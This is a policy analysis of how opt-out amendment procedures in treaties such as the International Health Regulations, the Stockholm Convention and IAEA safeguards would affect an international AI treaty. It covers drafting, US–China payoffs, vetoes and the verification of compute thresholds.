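Governments also have to carry out what they adopt. Flag states inspect their own ships, or appoint others to do it, and a government that lost a vote may do this badly without formally objecting. The same governments meet every year on other subjects, so today's majority has reason to treat the minority as it would want to be treated later.

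The working group sought consensus but kept 2030 as its target even though several delegations thought the schedule unrealistic. Seeking consensus still takes time, and an opt-out procedure doesn't remove the reasons for doing it. The same reasons would apply to an AI treaty, and the first would probably be stronger, since a few states host most of the activity the treaty would regulate.

### How opt-outs affect drafting

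Opt-outs could shorten drafting because a reluctant state can let the others adopt an amendment and object afterwards, whereas under a unanimity rule it has to win concessions or block the text. The survey of environmental treaties is consistent with this, though it did not measure drafting time.

The effect is weaker when an objection doesn't fully protect the objecting state, as when foreign ports refuse ship certificates from a state that rejected a SOLAS amendment. If states banned imports of AI services that didn't meet a treaty's requirements, a state that opted out would still lose customers, so it would have a reason to fight the amendment during drafting.

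Opt-outs can also weaken the text, because drafters want as few objections as possible. How far they should go depends on how much of the regulated activity the reluctant state has. Suppose it hosts a share w of frontier AI development and will accept a rule only up to strictness a, while all the others will accept a stricter level b. If a rule's benefit is its strictness multiplied by the share of development it covers, the strict text achieves (1 − w)b and the weaker text achieves a. The weaker text does more good when

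w > 1 − a/b

If the reluctant state will accept a rule half as strict as the others want, drafters should weaken the rule only if that state hosts more than half of frontier development. If it hosts 60%, the weaker text is better because half the strictness everywhere beats full strictness over 40% of development. If it hosts 2%, they should keep the strict text and let the state object. This formula is crude because strictness isn't a single number, some safeguards work only above a minimum level, and the other states may refuse the strict rule if their largest competitor is exempt. But it shows why opt-outs can do little harm to a shipping rule and a lot to an AI rule.

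Texts can be weak even without opt-outs. The autonomous ships code lets each government decide whether the international training standards for seafarers apply to people who operate ships remotely, and leaves binding standards for later. The code is voluntary, so no government could have been trying to avoid an objection. The committee wanted experience with remote operations before it set firm requirements, which is a good reason to leave a rule loose for a while. An AI treaty's drafters would often have the same reason, so a vague requirement in the annex wouldn't by itself show that the opt-out had weakened it.

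## How the International Health Regulations shortened their window

In 2022 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) cut the window for objecting to amendments to the International Health Regulations from 18 months to 10. The Regulations set out how countries must detect and report outbreaks, and how they may treat travellers, ships and aircraft during an outbreak. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of all WHO members, amends them by an opt-out procedure. A rejection exempts only the state that sends it, however many states reject the amendment. A state can also accept an amendment with a reservation, which exempts it from one part.

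The Assembly last rewrote the Regulations as a whole in 2005, two years after the SARS outbreak. States had 18 months from the day the WHO's Director-General notified them of the new text to reject it or make a reservation, and it would enter into force 24 months after that notification. The same periods applied to later amendments, even minor ones. The first amendment, in 2014, made yellow fever vaccination certificates valid for life. Although no state rejected it, it did not enter into force until July 2016.

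### Two years to shorten the timetable

COVID-19 made the long periods for rejecting amendments and bringing them into force hard to defend. If the Assembly had amended the Regulations in May 2020, the new rules would not have bound any state before May 2022. In January 2022 the United States proposed changes to 13 articles (reprinted for the Assembly in WHO, 2022). Many were meant to speed up the response to outbreaks. One would have given a state 48 hours to accept or refuse the WHO's help. A separate change would have cut both periods for future amendments to six months, so that an amendment would take effect as soon as the window for rejecting it closed.

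The Assembly agreed only to the change in the periods, and softened it. States would have 10 months to reject an amendment, which would enter into force after 12 months. This halved the two-year wait (Fletcher 2022, *Assembly Approves Process to Update International Health Regulations on Pandemic Response*). It also cut the gap between the end of the window and entry into force from six months to two, so states have less time to learn who has opted out before the new rule binds them.

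The amendment that shortened the periods was itself subject to the old, longer ones. According to the WHO's notice in Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), the Assembly adopted the change on 28 May 2022, states could reject it until 1 December 2023, and it entered into force on 31 May 2024. The change took 28 months from the US proposal and shortened the process for each later amendment by 12 months. The original six-month version would have taken just as long. The drafters of an AI treaty would therefore do better to start with a short window than to plan on shortening it later.

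### Two timetables in one treaty

Four states rejected the 2022 change and kept the old periods. Iran gave no reason. The Netherlands said it could not meet its constitutional requirements before the deadline, and New Zealand wanted more time to consider the change. Only Slovakia objected to the shorter periods themselves. States were then negotiating much larger amendments, and Slovakia's newly formed government wanted longer to prepare for whatever they agreed.

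Those negotiations had started at the same Assembly in May 2022 and drew more than 300 proposals. States adopted a much smaller package by consensus on 1 June 2024, the day after the shorter periods took effect. It created a new highest alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and required each state to designate a national authority for the Regulations. It also gave the WHO a role in securing fair access to vaccines and other health products.

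The window for rejecting the 2024 amendments did not open until 19 September 2024, 110 days after adoption, because the WHO first had to align the text in six official languages. In 2022 the same step had taken three days. States had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments, which entered into force on 19 September 2025, almost 16 months after adoption. The delay in notifying states offset more than a quarter of the 12 months that the shorter periods saved.

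By then the parties had split into several groups.

| Group | Parties | Position on 19 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted both changes | About 180 | Bound by the 2024 amendments |
| Accepted with reservations | Holy See, Switzerland | Waiting until other states could no longer object to the reservations |
| Rejected only the 2022 change | Iran, New Zealand, Slovakia | Bound by the older text, with until 19 March 2026 to reject the 2024 amendments |
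| Rejected only the 2024 amendments | Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, Philippines, United States | Bound by the older text, with the new, shorter periods |
| Rejected both | Netherlands | Bound by the older text, with the old periods |

The 2024 amendments were due to enter into force on 19 September 2026 for the three states that rejected only the 2022 change, a year later than for most parties, unless those states also rejected the 2024 amendments. The two timetables also affect smaller steps, such as objecting to reservations. Most parties had until 8 November 2025 to object to the reservations made by Switzerland and the Holy See, but the four states on the old periods had until 8 February 2026, so Switzerland and the Holy See had to wait three extra months.

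It is also unclear how a pandemic emergency declared by the Director-General would apply to the states that rejected the 2024 amendments, since they have not accepted that level of alert. The amendments set up an implementation committee open to "all States Parties" but do not make clear whether a state that rejected them may take part. An AI treaty that added a new danger level by amendment would have to settle both questions in advance.

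### The rejections of 2025

Eleven of the 196 parties rejected the 2024 amendments, according to a WHO announcement published in the Ugandan newspaper New Vision. The WHO received ten of the rejections between 4 and 19 July 2025, the last 16 days of the window. The Netherlands had already rejected the amendments in February 2025, although its own window ran until March 2026.

Seven of the eleven states that rejected the amendments cited unfinished domestic procedures: Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines. Several supported the amendments. Germany "greatly regrets" having to reject them, and the Philippines had started to put them into practice. Argentina cited a review of the legal, institutional and budgetary consequences, Israel cited "current circumstances", and Italy gave no reason.

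The United States gave no reason in its formal note either, but its government explained the decision publicly on 18 July, the day before the deadline. In *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), the US health department (HHS) claimed that the amendments would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions, and complained that the process was rushed, without enough debate or public input. In a joint statement that HHS released the same day, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that the terms were vague and that the amendments threatened free speech, privacy and national sovereignty. They also argued that the amendments did too little about political influence on the WHO, above all from China, and would force countries to adopt digital health documents.

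Some of these claims don't fit the text well. The WHO replied that it has no authority under the Regulations to compel countries to act, and the amended rules still provide for paper vaccination certificates. Switzerland shared the American concern about speech. It made a reservation on the duty to counter misinformation, citing freedom of expression, and accepted the rest of the amendments. The United States could have made reservations for some of its objections, but it rejected all the amendments.

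The US government also argued in the joint statement that it should act because staying silent would bind it to the amendments, even though it was leaving the WHO. A state that opposes an organisation may therefore still have to watch the organisation's deadlines, at least until its withdrawal takes effect.

The list of rejections has since become shorter. A state can withdraw its rejection at any time, and the amendments then bind it as soon as the WHO receives the notice, provided the 12 months have passed. Rebel News, a Canadian outlet critical of the WHO, reported in its November 2026 article *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* that Canada has accepted the amendments and that they entered into force there on 19 May 2026. It also reported that the United States dates its withdrawal from the WHO to 22 January 2026. The United States has not indicated in its statements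 that it plans to reverse its rejection.

### Whether parliaments had enough time

Critics of short windows object that a state can be bound by its silence before its parliament can act. Ten months may be enough for officials to study a text but too short for a government that must also prepare and win a parliamentary vote. European Union member states first waited for a joint decision inviting them to accept the amendments. The decision came on 26 May 2025, less than eight weeks before the deadline, and Hungary complained that this left too little time for its legislative procedure.

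Defenders of the shorter window can reply that governments have simple ways to protect their parliaments. One is to reject the amendment first and withdraw the rejection after parliament votes, as Canada did and as Austria, Brazil and Germany promised to do. Another is the extra year that the Regulations give a state to adjust its laws, if it asks before the window closes. Croatia, Cyprus, France, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Malta and South Africa all asked for more time. But the amendment already binds the state during that year, so the extra time doesn't help a government that needs its parliament's approval before it can be bound.

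Ten months was enough for some governments. The United Kingdom accepted all the amendments after a cross-government review led by its health department, according to a ministerial answer published by UK Parliament. Officials carried out that review, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a parliament could have decided.

The Dutch case weakens the argument for a longer window. The Netherlands had 18 months to consider the 2022 change, which only altered some deadlines, and still could not finish in time. It then had 18 months for the 2024 amendments and predicted five months in that it would miss that deadline too. For a state like this, extending the window from 10 months to 18 delays everyone else without securing that state's acceptance.

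Under the current regulations, a government that needs a few more months sends the same legal notice as one that opposes the amendment, and other states must read the covering letter to tell them apart. This would be a problem for an AI treaty too, but the treaty could provide a separate notice for states awaiting parliamentary approval, with a date by which they must decide. A state would still be exempt while it waited, so this would work only if other states could tolerate the exemption for that long.

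The US complaint about a rushed process was more about the negotiations than the window. The talks had lasted two years, and the United States had helped start them with its own proposals. But Slovakia made a similar point in 2023, noting that the negotiators were seeking an exemption from the rule that proposed amendments must reach all parties four months before the Assembly. A short window is easier to defend if parliaments have seen a nearly final text before it opens.

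### What the shorter window changed

The shorter periods brought the 2024 amendments into force a year earlier for about 180 parties. This cut the time from the first US proposal to entry into force by about a fifth, from 56 months to 44. Negotiation took 28 of those 44 months. Even during the new 12-month delay, AI time horizons would grow eightfold if they kept doubling every four months.

The increase in rejections is harder to interpret.

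| Change | Time to reject / to entry into force | From adoption to entry into force | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 rewrite | 18 / 24 months | 25 months | 0 |
| 2014 yellow fever rule | 18 / 24 months | 26 months | 0 |
| 2022 shorter periods | 18 / 24 months | 24 months | 4 |
| 2024 amendments | 10 / 12 months | 16 months | 11 |

Rejections rose from four to eleven after the window was shortened, but they had already risen from none to four under the 18-month window, so something besides its length was changing. Of the eleven states that rejected the amendments in 2025, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States did not cite a lack of time, and the Netherlands had the longer window. The shorter window could therefore have caused at most six rejections, those by Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany and the Philippines. None of these six had rejected the 2022 change,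 although that change was also much easier to accept.

Canada provides the clearest evidence that the length of the window mattered. It accepted the 2022 change on 24 May 2024, a week before entry into force, using nearly all of the 24 months. It had only 12 months for the 2024 amendments and rejected them, then accepted them after about 20 months in total. Under the old periods it could probably have accepted them without rejecting them first. However, those periods would not have bound Canada until September 2026, four months later than it was bound. Counting rejections therefore makes the shorter window look worse than it was.

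Longer windows can also lead to rejections, because they leave more time for a change of government. A new Slovak government rejected the 2022 change on 30 November 2023, a day before the deadline. A 10-month window would have closed eight months earlier. The US administration that rejected the 2024 amendments took office seven months after the Assembly adopted them. If the United States had obtained the six-month window it proposed in 2022, and the WHO had sent its notice in three days as it did that year, the window would have closed in December 2024, before President Trump's inauguration. But a new government that finds itself bound by rules it opposes may leave the treaty.

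The politics of the period make any comparison uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* records that several members of the US Congress raised concerns about sovereignty during the negotiations, well before the window opened. Munoz Tellez (2025), writing for the South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, describes growing nationalist pressure and deliberate misinformation about the WHO's powers. The 2024 amendments also covered more contested subjects than the changes of 2014 and 2022.

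A parallel negotiation suggests that the opt-out procedure itself saved more time than the shorter window. Many of the same governments were negotiating a separate Pandemic Agreement, which needs signature and ratification. They adopted it in May 2025, but it cannot open for signature until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the resulting benefits. As Rebel News reports, they missed the May 2026 deadline for that annex, and talks in November 2026 also ended without a final text. By then the amended Regulations had been in force for over a year, though the comparison is uneven because the annex deals with harder questions about money and access to vaccines.

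So far, only the 2024 amendments have gone through the shorter periods. A routine amendment, like the 2014 yellow fever rule, would be a better test of whether 10 months is too short, because few governments would have a political reason to reject it.

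## What happens if a leading AI state opts out

When one party opts out of an amendment, the old rule still governs its relations with each of the other parties. In a treaty with n parties, that is n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of states, or 2/n of them.

| Parties | Pairs | Pairs under the old rule after one opt-out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 11,175 | 149 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
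| 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

This count treats every pair as equally important, which is reasonable for 150 similar states but misleading for AI. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 150 states join an AI treaty, the United States and China each host 45% of frontier development, and the other 148 split the remaining 10% equally. If each pair is weighted by the product of its two states' shares, an American opt-out keeps 83% of the total weight under the old rule, while an opt-out by one of the 148 small states keeps only 0.2% there. So an AI treaty could have nearly universal membership and still behave much like the two-party treaty in the last row, where one opt-out prevents the amendment from applying at all.

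A state that opted out of an amendment would still be bound by the earlier version of the treaty. If the United States rejected a lower compute threshold, for example, the old threshold would still apply to it. But an old threshold covers less each year as algorithms become more efficient, so repeated opt-outs would gradually make the treaty ineffective even if no state withdrew.

If China accepted the amendment and the United States opted out, the usual rules for amended treaties would mean that China owed the new duties to the 148 other parties but not to the United States. China would still have to comply, while the state whose behaviour it most wanted to change would be exempt.

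### A race between two states

Whether one opt-out leads to another depends on how burdensome the amendment is and how much a state gains by avoiding it alone. Suppose two rival states must each accept or reject an amendment that requires months of extra testing before the release of a powerful model. Each state gains 6 in avoided danger if both follow the rule, 2 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Following the rule lowers a state's payoff by 1. If only one state opts out, it gains an advantage d in the race and the other loses the same amount.

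| Advantage d | Both accept | One opts out: payoff to that state / to the other | Both opt out | Best reply if the rival accepts | Best reply if the rival opts out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 each | 2 / 1 | 0 each | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | 5 each | 4 / −1 | 0 each | Accept | Opt out |
| 4 | 5 each | 6 / −3 | 0 each | Opt out | Opt out |

If its rival accepts, a state gains 4 in safety by accepting (6 instead of 2), at a cost of 1 + d. If the rival opts out, the state gains only 2 by accepting, at the same cost. With these numbers, a state should accept regardless of what its rival does when d is below 1, copy its rival when d is between 1 and 3, and opt out regardless when d is above 3.

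AI rules would fall at different points in this range. A duty to protect a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft hardly slows a developer and may help it keep a lead, so a state has reason to follow the rule even if others don't. A state that obeyed a low cap on training compute could lose its position if its rival ignored the cap. Testing delays probably fall in between, depending on their length.

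The opt-out does the most damage in the middle case, because both states would prefer the treaty to work. With d = 2, a state does better by accepting only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to accept. An opt-out procedure makes that hard to judge, since silence means acceptance and a state can wait until the last day to reject. Parties to the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants had until late February 2025 to reject three additions to its list of chemicals. Six did so, five of them in the final eight days. The US government announced its rejection of the 2024 health amendments a day before the deadline, which would have left a rival that had planned to copy the United States one day to do so.

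Among other things, the example leaves out that treaty parties meet again, so a state that opts out this year may see its rival reject the next amendment. With d = 4, a state that accepts every time gets 5 in each round, while a state that opts out gets 6 once and then 0 if its rival never accepts again. Accepting is then better as long as the state values each round at more than a sixth of the one before. But this argument fails if a government believes that one opt-out could give it a lead its rival can never close. Some people expect advanced AI to give such a lead.

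The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If one thinks the danger is half as large, it gains 3 when both follow the rule and 1 when only one does. At d = 2, it opts out whatever its rival does, and the rival does best to follow the rule. So one sceptical government can undo an amendment that the other considers clearly worthwhile.

### How powerful states treat amendments

The survey of environmental treaties gives some idea of which amendment procedures powerful states prefer. Treaties that include the United States or Russia are more likely than others to have Hard Veto procedures, in which nothing changes until every party consents. They are less likely to have Hard Majority procedures, in which a majority adopts the change and no state can opt out. China's treaties more often have Soft Majority procedures, in which a majority adopts the change but a state can opt out. In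 this respect China is closer to Senegal, Peru and Mexico than to the other major powers.

China's treaty record doesn't show that it is relaxed about majority rule. China had signed only 90 of the treaties, against an average of 174 for the countries that the researchers compared, and it mostly joined large ones, with 102 members on average compared with 67 for the others. Large treaties tend to use majority procedures because unanimity is hard to reach among many parties, so treaty size could explain much of the difference. The researchers present their results as correlations and leave the causes to later work. Their data also end in 2015 and cover only environmental treaties, where the stakes for a major power are usually lower than they would be in AI.

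China's record under the Stockholm Convention is more direct evidence. When the parties add a chemical, the UN notifies every government, and the addition binds each party a year later unless that party gives notice that it can't accept it. But a state may declare when it joins that no addition will bind it until it ratifies, which makes the procedure opt-in for that state. The United Nations' official record of the treaty, *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, shows that 18 of the 186 parties had such declarations in force in May 2026, including China, India, Russia, Canada and Australia.

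An earlier count put China at 11 of 20 additions, India at eight and Australia at none. Three more additions, the pesticide methoxychlor and two industrial chemicals, took effect on 26 February 2025, according to the Stockholm Convention secretariat. The following update, based on the UN record, uses the same method, which counts a chemical twice if it is listed in two annexes. It leaves out the amendments that the UN sent to governments in October and December 2025, which were not yet in force in May 2026.

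| State | Additions accepted, out of 23 | Latest acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| China | 17 | March 2023 |
| Russia | 10 | August 2020 |
| India | 8 | December 2020 |
| Australia | 0 | None |

The United States is not in the table because it signed the convention in 2001 and never ratified it.

China eventually accepts most additions, but its ratifications have come about two to seven years after the UN sent out the text, whereas an ordinary party is bound after one year. It has not yet accepted anything adopted since 2019. Its fastest ratification took 26 months. If AI time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow about 90-fold in that time. India has been even slower. Down To Earth's *Ominous exemptions* (2025) reports that India had acted on only seven of the 33 chemicals listed for elimination.

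The convention has kept working despite all of this. Most parties are bound by default, and a government that bans a pesticide at home usually gains from the ban even if China hasn't ratified it yet, so d in the payoff example is small. The convention is therefore a poor guide to how well an AI treaty would survive the same behaviour, although it is a fair guide to how large states behave when a treaty lets them delay.

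### What Washington and Beijing have said

By the end of November 2026, neither the United States nor China had committed to binding international rules on frontier AI. The two governments held their first AI dialogue that September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Trump and President Xi Jinping reached no binding agreement at their Washington summit on 25 September. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay "under human control".

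The summit did produce a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States had also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI.

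The tone was warmer on 10 November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is the closest the dialogue has come to the subject matter of a technical annex. But exchanging practices doesn't oblige either side to adopt them, and Bessent warned in the same speech against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

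Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, neither government included the agreement in a written statement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentioned human control of AI but named no limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

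On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us". He didn't say what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement was still a notable change, because he had long argued that regulation would help China. Days earlier in Shenzhen, however, he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", which Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quoted. The state-controlled Chinese newspaper also quoted the economist Cui Fan, who thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead.

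At home, the US government has preferred voluntary commitments. In an accord with the government, leading AI companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House set these deadlines in a meeting with six companies, and they are much tighter than any treaty amendment could meet.

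The statements are compatible with a narrow bilateral deal but hard to reconcile with a treaty in which other states could adopt rules for the United States by majority vote. An opt-out would be most destructive in a two-party deal, which is what Trump's phrase "the two of us" describes. Chinese leaders have spoken more favourably of common rules, but their general support for human control of AI is weak evidence that Beijing would let a compute threshold bind it just because it had not objected. Its Stockholm declaration suggests that it would not.

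### Giving named states a veto

One way to avoid a one-sided amendment is to let it take effect only if neither of the leading AI states objects. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water has a similar rule. A majority of its parties can adopt an amendment that binds the rest, but the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, its "Original Parties", can each veto it. Such rules are meant to ensure that no state has to restrain itself while its main rival is exempt.

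If one objection blocks the amendment for both states, opting out alone no longer brings an advantage in the payoff example. A state that objects gets 0, and a state that accepts gets 5 if its rival also accepts and 0 otherwise. Accepting is then the better choice even when d = 4, provided each state can tell whether the other complies.

The drawback is that one government can freeze the rule for everyone. A state that leads under the old threshold, or that thinks the danger is small, could object to every update. The 148 other parties would then lose amendments that might have been useful among themselves. The list of named states would also go out of date if a third country became a leading developer, unless the treaty tied the list to a measure such as computing power, as weighted objection rules do.

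A less drastic option would be a second, shorter window of perhaps two months in which the other parties could withdraw their acceptance if a leading state objected. The International Health Regulations similarly give other states extra time to oppose reservations. With d = 2 or d = 4, a state would expect its rival to opt out too, so it would have little to gain by opting out. With d = 0, the rival would keep the rule because it is worth following alone. Two more months would let time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.4 at the four-month doubling rate, which seems a small drawback. However, a single objection could set off a wave of withdrawals by states that had no strong view of their own.

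### Making objections temporary or harder to justify

A treaty could also make objections expire after, say, a year. The amendment would then bind the objecting state unless it objected again. SOLAS already allows temporary exemptions of up to a year.

The Stockholm Convention shows why the treaty has to set the date on which an opt-out ends. In November 2014 the European Union rejected the listing of a flame retardant, HBCDD, because the decision conflicted with EU law that was still being revised. It said it would accept the listing after 21 August 2015. Two days before that date, it extended its rejection indefinitely, and it withdrew the rejection in April 2016. Serbia, which aligned itself with the EU, gave the same date but did not accept the listing until July 2017. States that give no date can take longer. New Zealand told the UN in August 2010 that it was "currently unable" to accept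 nine new chemicals, and it remained unable for more than six years.

These governments supported the convention and were mostly short of time, so a fixed expiry date might have hurried them without changing their policy. It would do less about a government that opposes the amendment and is willing to renew its objection every year. An expiry date also doesn't help in the first year, when AI time horizons could grow eightfold. A shorter exemption would reduce the advantage of opting out, and if it brought d below 1 in the payoff example, the rival would have no reason to follow. For an AI rule, that may mean exemptions of a few months.

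The treaty could also require an objecting state to give its reasons and show that it has equivalent measures in place. Reasons alone would do little, because a government can cite sovereignty or unfinished legislation and carry on, as several did with the 2024 health amendments. The equivalence requirement could be more effective because a state that disliked the treaty's list of tests could use its own only if they detected the same abilities, and a state that rejected a lower compute threshold would have to show that its domestic rule covered the same models.

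If a state could opt out only by taking equivalent safety measures, it would gain little speed over its rival. Cutting d from 2 to 0.5 is enough to make acceptance the rival's best reply to an opt-out. But the condition means little if the objecting state judges equivalence itself, and the state has almost no opt-out if the other parties judge it. Equivalence is also harder to judge for a test of whether a model deceives its evaluators than for a numerical limit, since experts don't yet agree on how to measure deception.

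### Removing the opt-out for core rules

The strictest remedy is to allow opt-outs on details but not on the rules that the treaty can't work without. Parties could still opt out of changes to reporting formats and chip registers, while changes to the compute threshold and the main testing duties would bind every party once a majority had adopted them. But the core rules of an AI treaty would include the ones that need updating most often, which are also the ones that a leading state would most want to control.

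There is little experience of imposing important treaty amendments on states that object. Most of the 16 procedures in the survey that can bind a state without its agreement cover limited matters. Parties to the plant protection convention, for example, can bind a minority only if the amendment creates no new obligations. A few procedures allow a majority to impose something important, but no one had amended those treaties at the time of the survey.

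For now, leading AI states probably wouldn't join a treaty without an opt-out. The United States has rejected health amendments partly because they would have bound it if it stayed silent, 18 states have refused to let silence bind them on chemicals, and Washington's statements in 2026 rule out accepting rules that foreign governments could impose. A treaty that kept its strict procedure but lost both leading states would regulate very little.

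Defenders of the opt-out can add that states sometimes loosen their conditions after joining. Slovakia, Spain and Estonia joined the Stockholm Convention with declarations that they would ratify each added chemical separately, and later withdrew them. But as EU members they already had to follow EU law on the same chemicals, so they gave up less than China or Russia would. An opt-out also doesn't guarantee that a state will join. The United States has stayed outside the Stockholm Convention even though as a member it could reject any added chemical.

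The value of an opt-out also depends on how quickly the original rules lose value. Suppose a fully updated treaty that includes a leading state is worth 10. With an opt-out, the state is certain to join and accepts 40% of amendments. Without one, it has a 60% chance of joining and accepts every amendment if it does, so the strict treaty is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. If the original rules would still be worth 8 after a few years, the treaty with the opt-out is worth 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 8.8, which is clearly better than the strict treaty. If they would be worth only 2, it is worth 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.2, which is slightly worse.

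The first case is more realistic for ship safety or chemicals. A compute threshold is closer to the second case, which weakens the argument that any treaty that includes the leading states is better than none. But the 60% chance of joining is generous. If the real chance is 20%, the strict treaty is worth 2 and the opt-out is worth more in both cases. The leading states would probably accept a veto more easily than a majority rule, since a veto gives them the control that the United States has usually had in environmental treaties. It would also require Washington and Beijing to agree at the same time on every update to the core rules.

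## What opt-outs do to verification

States will accept limits on their AI developers only if they can tell whether their rivals are keeping to the same limits. An opt-out makes this harder even when nobody cheats, because inspectors have to check different states against different rules.

Suppose a treaty requires developers to declare any training run above 10^24 FLOP and open it to inspection. The parties lower the threshold to 2 × 10^23, and State A objects. A developer in State A then starts a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the old threshold but above the new one.

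### The steps of an inspection

Inspectors can find a state in violation only of rules it has accepted. The run is lawful in A, so they have no violation to find. If they learned of the run some other way, they could tell the other parties, but they couldn't call it a breach.

Inspectors also need a declaration in which the state lists its training runs, data centres or chips, because much of their work is comparing declarations with other evidence. State A has to list only runs above 10^24 FLOP, so it leaves this run out. The other parties therefore lose information as well as the limit, and can't tell whether A hosts one such run or twenty.

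Inspectors' access usually depends on the declaration. If they may visit any data centre that hosts a declared run, they need A's consent to visit a centre in A that hosts only smaller, undeclared runs.

Opt-outs also make measurements of total computing less useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes estimating a data centre's total computing with sensors such as power meters, then checking that the declared uses add up to that total. Suppose the sensors indicate 5 × 10^24 operations over three months and the declared runs account for 3 × 10^24. In a state bound by the new text, inspectors would demand an explanation for the other 2 × 10^24. In A, the difference could consist entirely of lawful runs that nobody had to declare, so inspectors could infer little from it.

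Opting out of a chip-reporting duty would weaken checks in other states too. If manufacturers report the chips they sell and importing states report the chips they receive, inspectors can compare the two totals. Once one importing state stops reporting, the totals will differ even if no chips are missing, so a real shortfall elsewhere is harder to notice.

### Nuclear inspections under different rules

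The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them, has worked for decades under rules that differ from state to state. Each state has its own safeguards agreement with the agency. The Additional Protocol, a separate agreement whose model text the IAEA approved in 1997, gives inspectors wider access to information and sites. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) explains that the protocol is meant to let inspectors draw conclusions about undeclared activities as well as declared ones.

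The Additional Protocol is voluntary, but it binds a state once it is in force there. According to Hiroshima for Peace, South Africa wants every state to adopt it, while Brazil opposes making it the standard. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025, and 144 of them also had Additional Protocols. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* breaks down the 188 states without nuclear weapons at the end of 2024.

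| Agreements in force | States | Share | Strongest conclusion the IAEA can draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol | 137 | 73% | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement only | 47 | 25% | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Neither | 4 | 2% | None |

A state doesn't receive the stronger conclusion as soon as it accepts the Protocol. At the end of 2022, the IAEA had reached that conclusion for 74 of the 134 states with both agreements, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024). The agency was still evaluating the other 60 and could vouch only for their declared material.

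Some states keep an old text for many years. States with little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most routine inspection. In 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors decided that the original version was a weakness in the system and approved a stricter one. Fiji, Mongolia, Oman and Sierra Leone switched to the stricter version only in 2024, and 15 states still had the original that year. The IAEA no longer draws conclusions about those 15.

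An AI inspectorate could likewise publish stronger or weaker conclusions depending on which rules a state had accepted. This would be honest and would give states a reason to accept updates. But a weaker conclusion about Fiji would matter little to other states, while one about the United States or China would leave them unsure about a large part of frontier AI development.

More frequent inspections don't make up for weaker inspection rights. Iran has no Additional Protocol in force. In its *Explanatory Note* (2025), Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA said that 493 of the 682 inspections the agency carried out in 32 states without the Protocol in 2024 took place in Iran, and presented this as proof of cooperation. The IAEA maintains that until Iran applies the Protocol, it can't give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear activities.

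### The dispute over Iran and Code 3.1

Each safeguards agreement has Subsidiary Arrangements, which hold technical details much as an annex does. Code 3.1 of these arrangements sets when a state must send the IAEA design information about a new nuclear facility. Under the original text, the state had to send it "normally not later than 180 days" before nuclear material first arrived. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) explains that under the modified text, the state must send it as soon as it decides to build the facility or authorises construction, whichever comes first. Iran agreed to the modified text in February 2003, according to the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009).

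On 25 March 2007, after the UN Security Council imposed new sanctions, Iran announced it was suspending the modified code (World Nuclear News, *Iran defiant as UN imposes further sanctions*). The IAEA replied that Iran couldn't change the arrangements unilaterally and that the safeguards agreement had no mechanism for suspending them. Iran withheld design information for a planned power reactor at Darkhovin, among other things.

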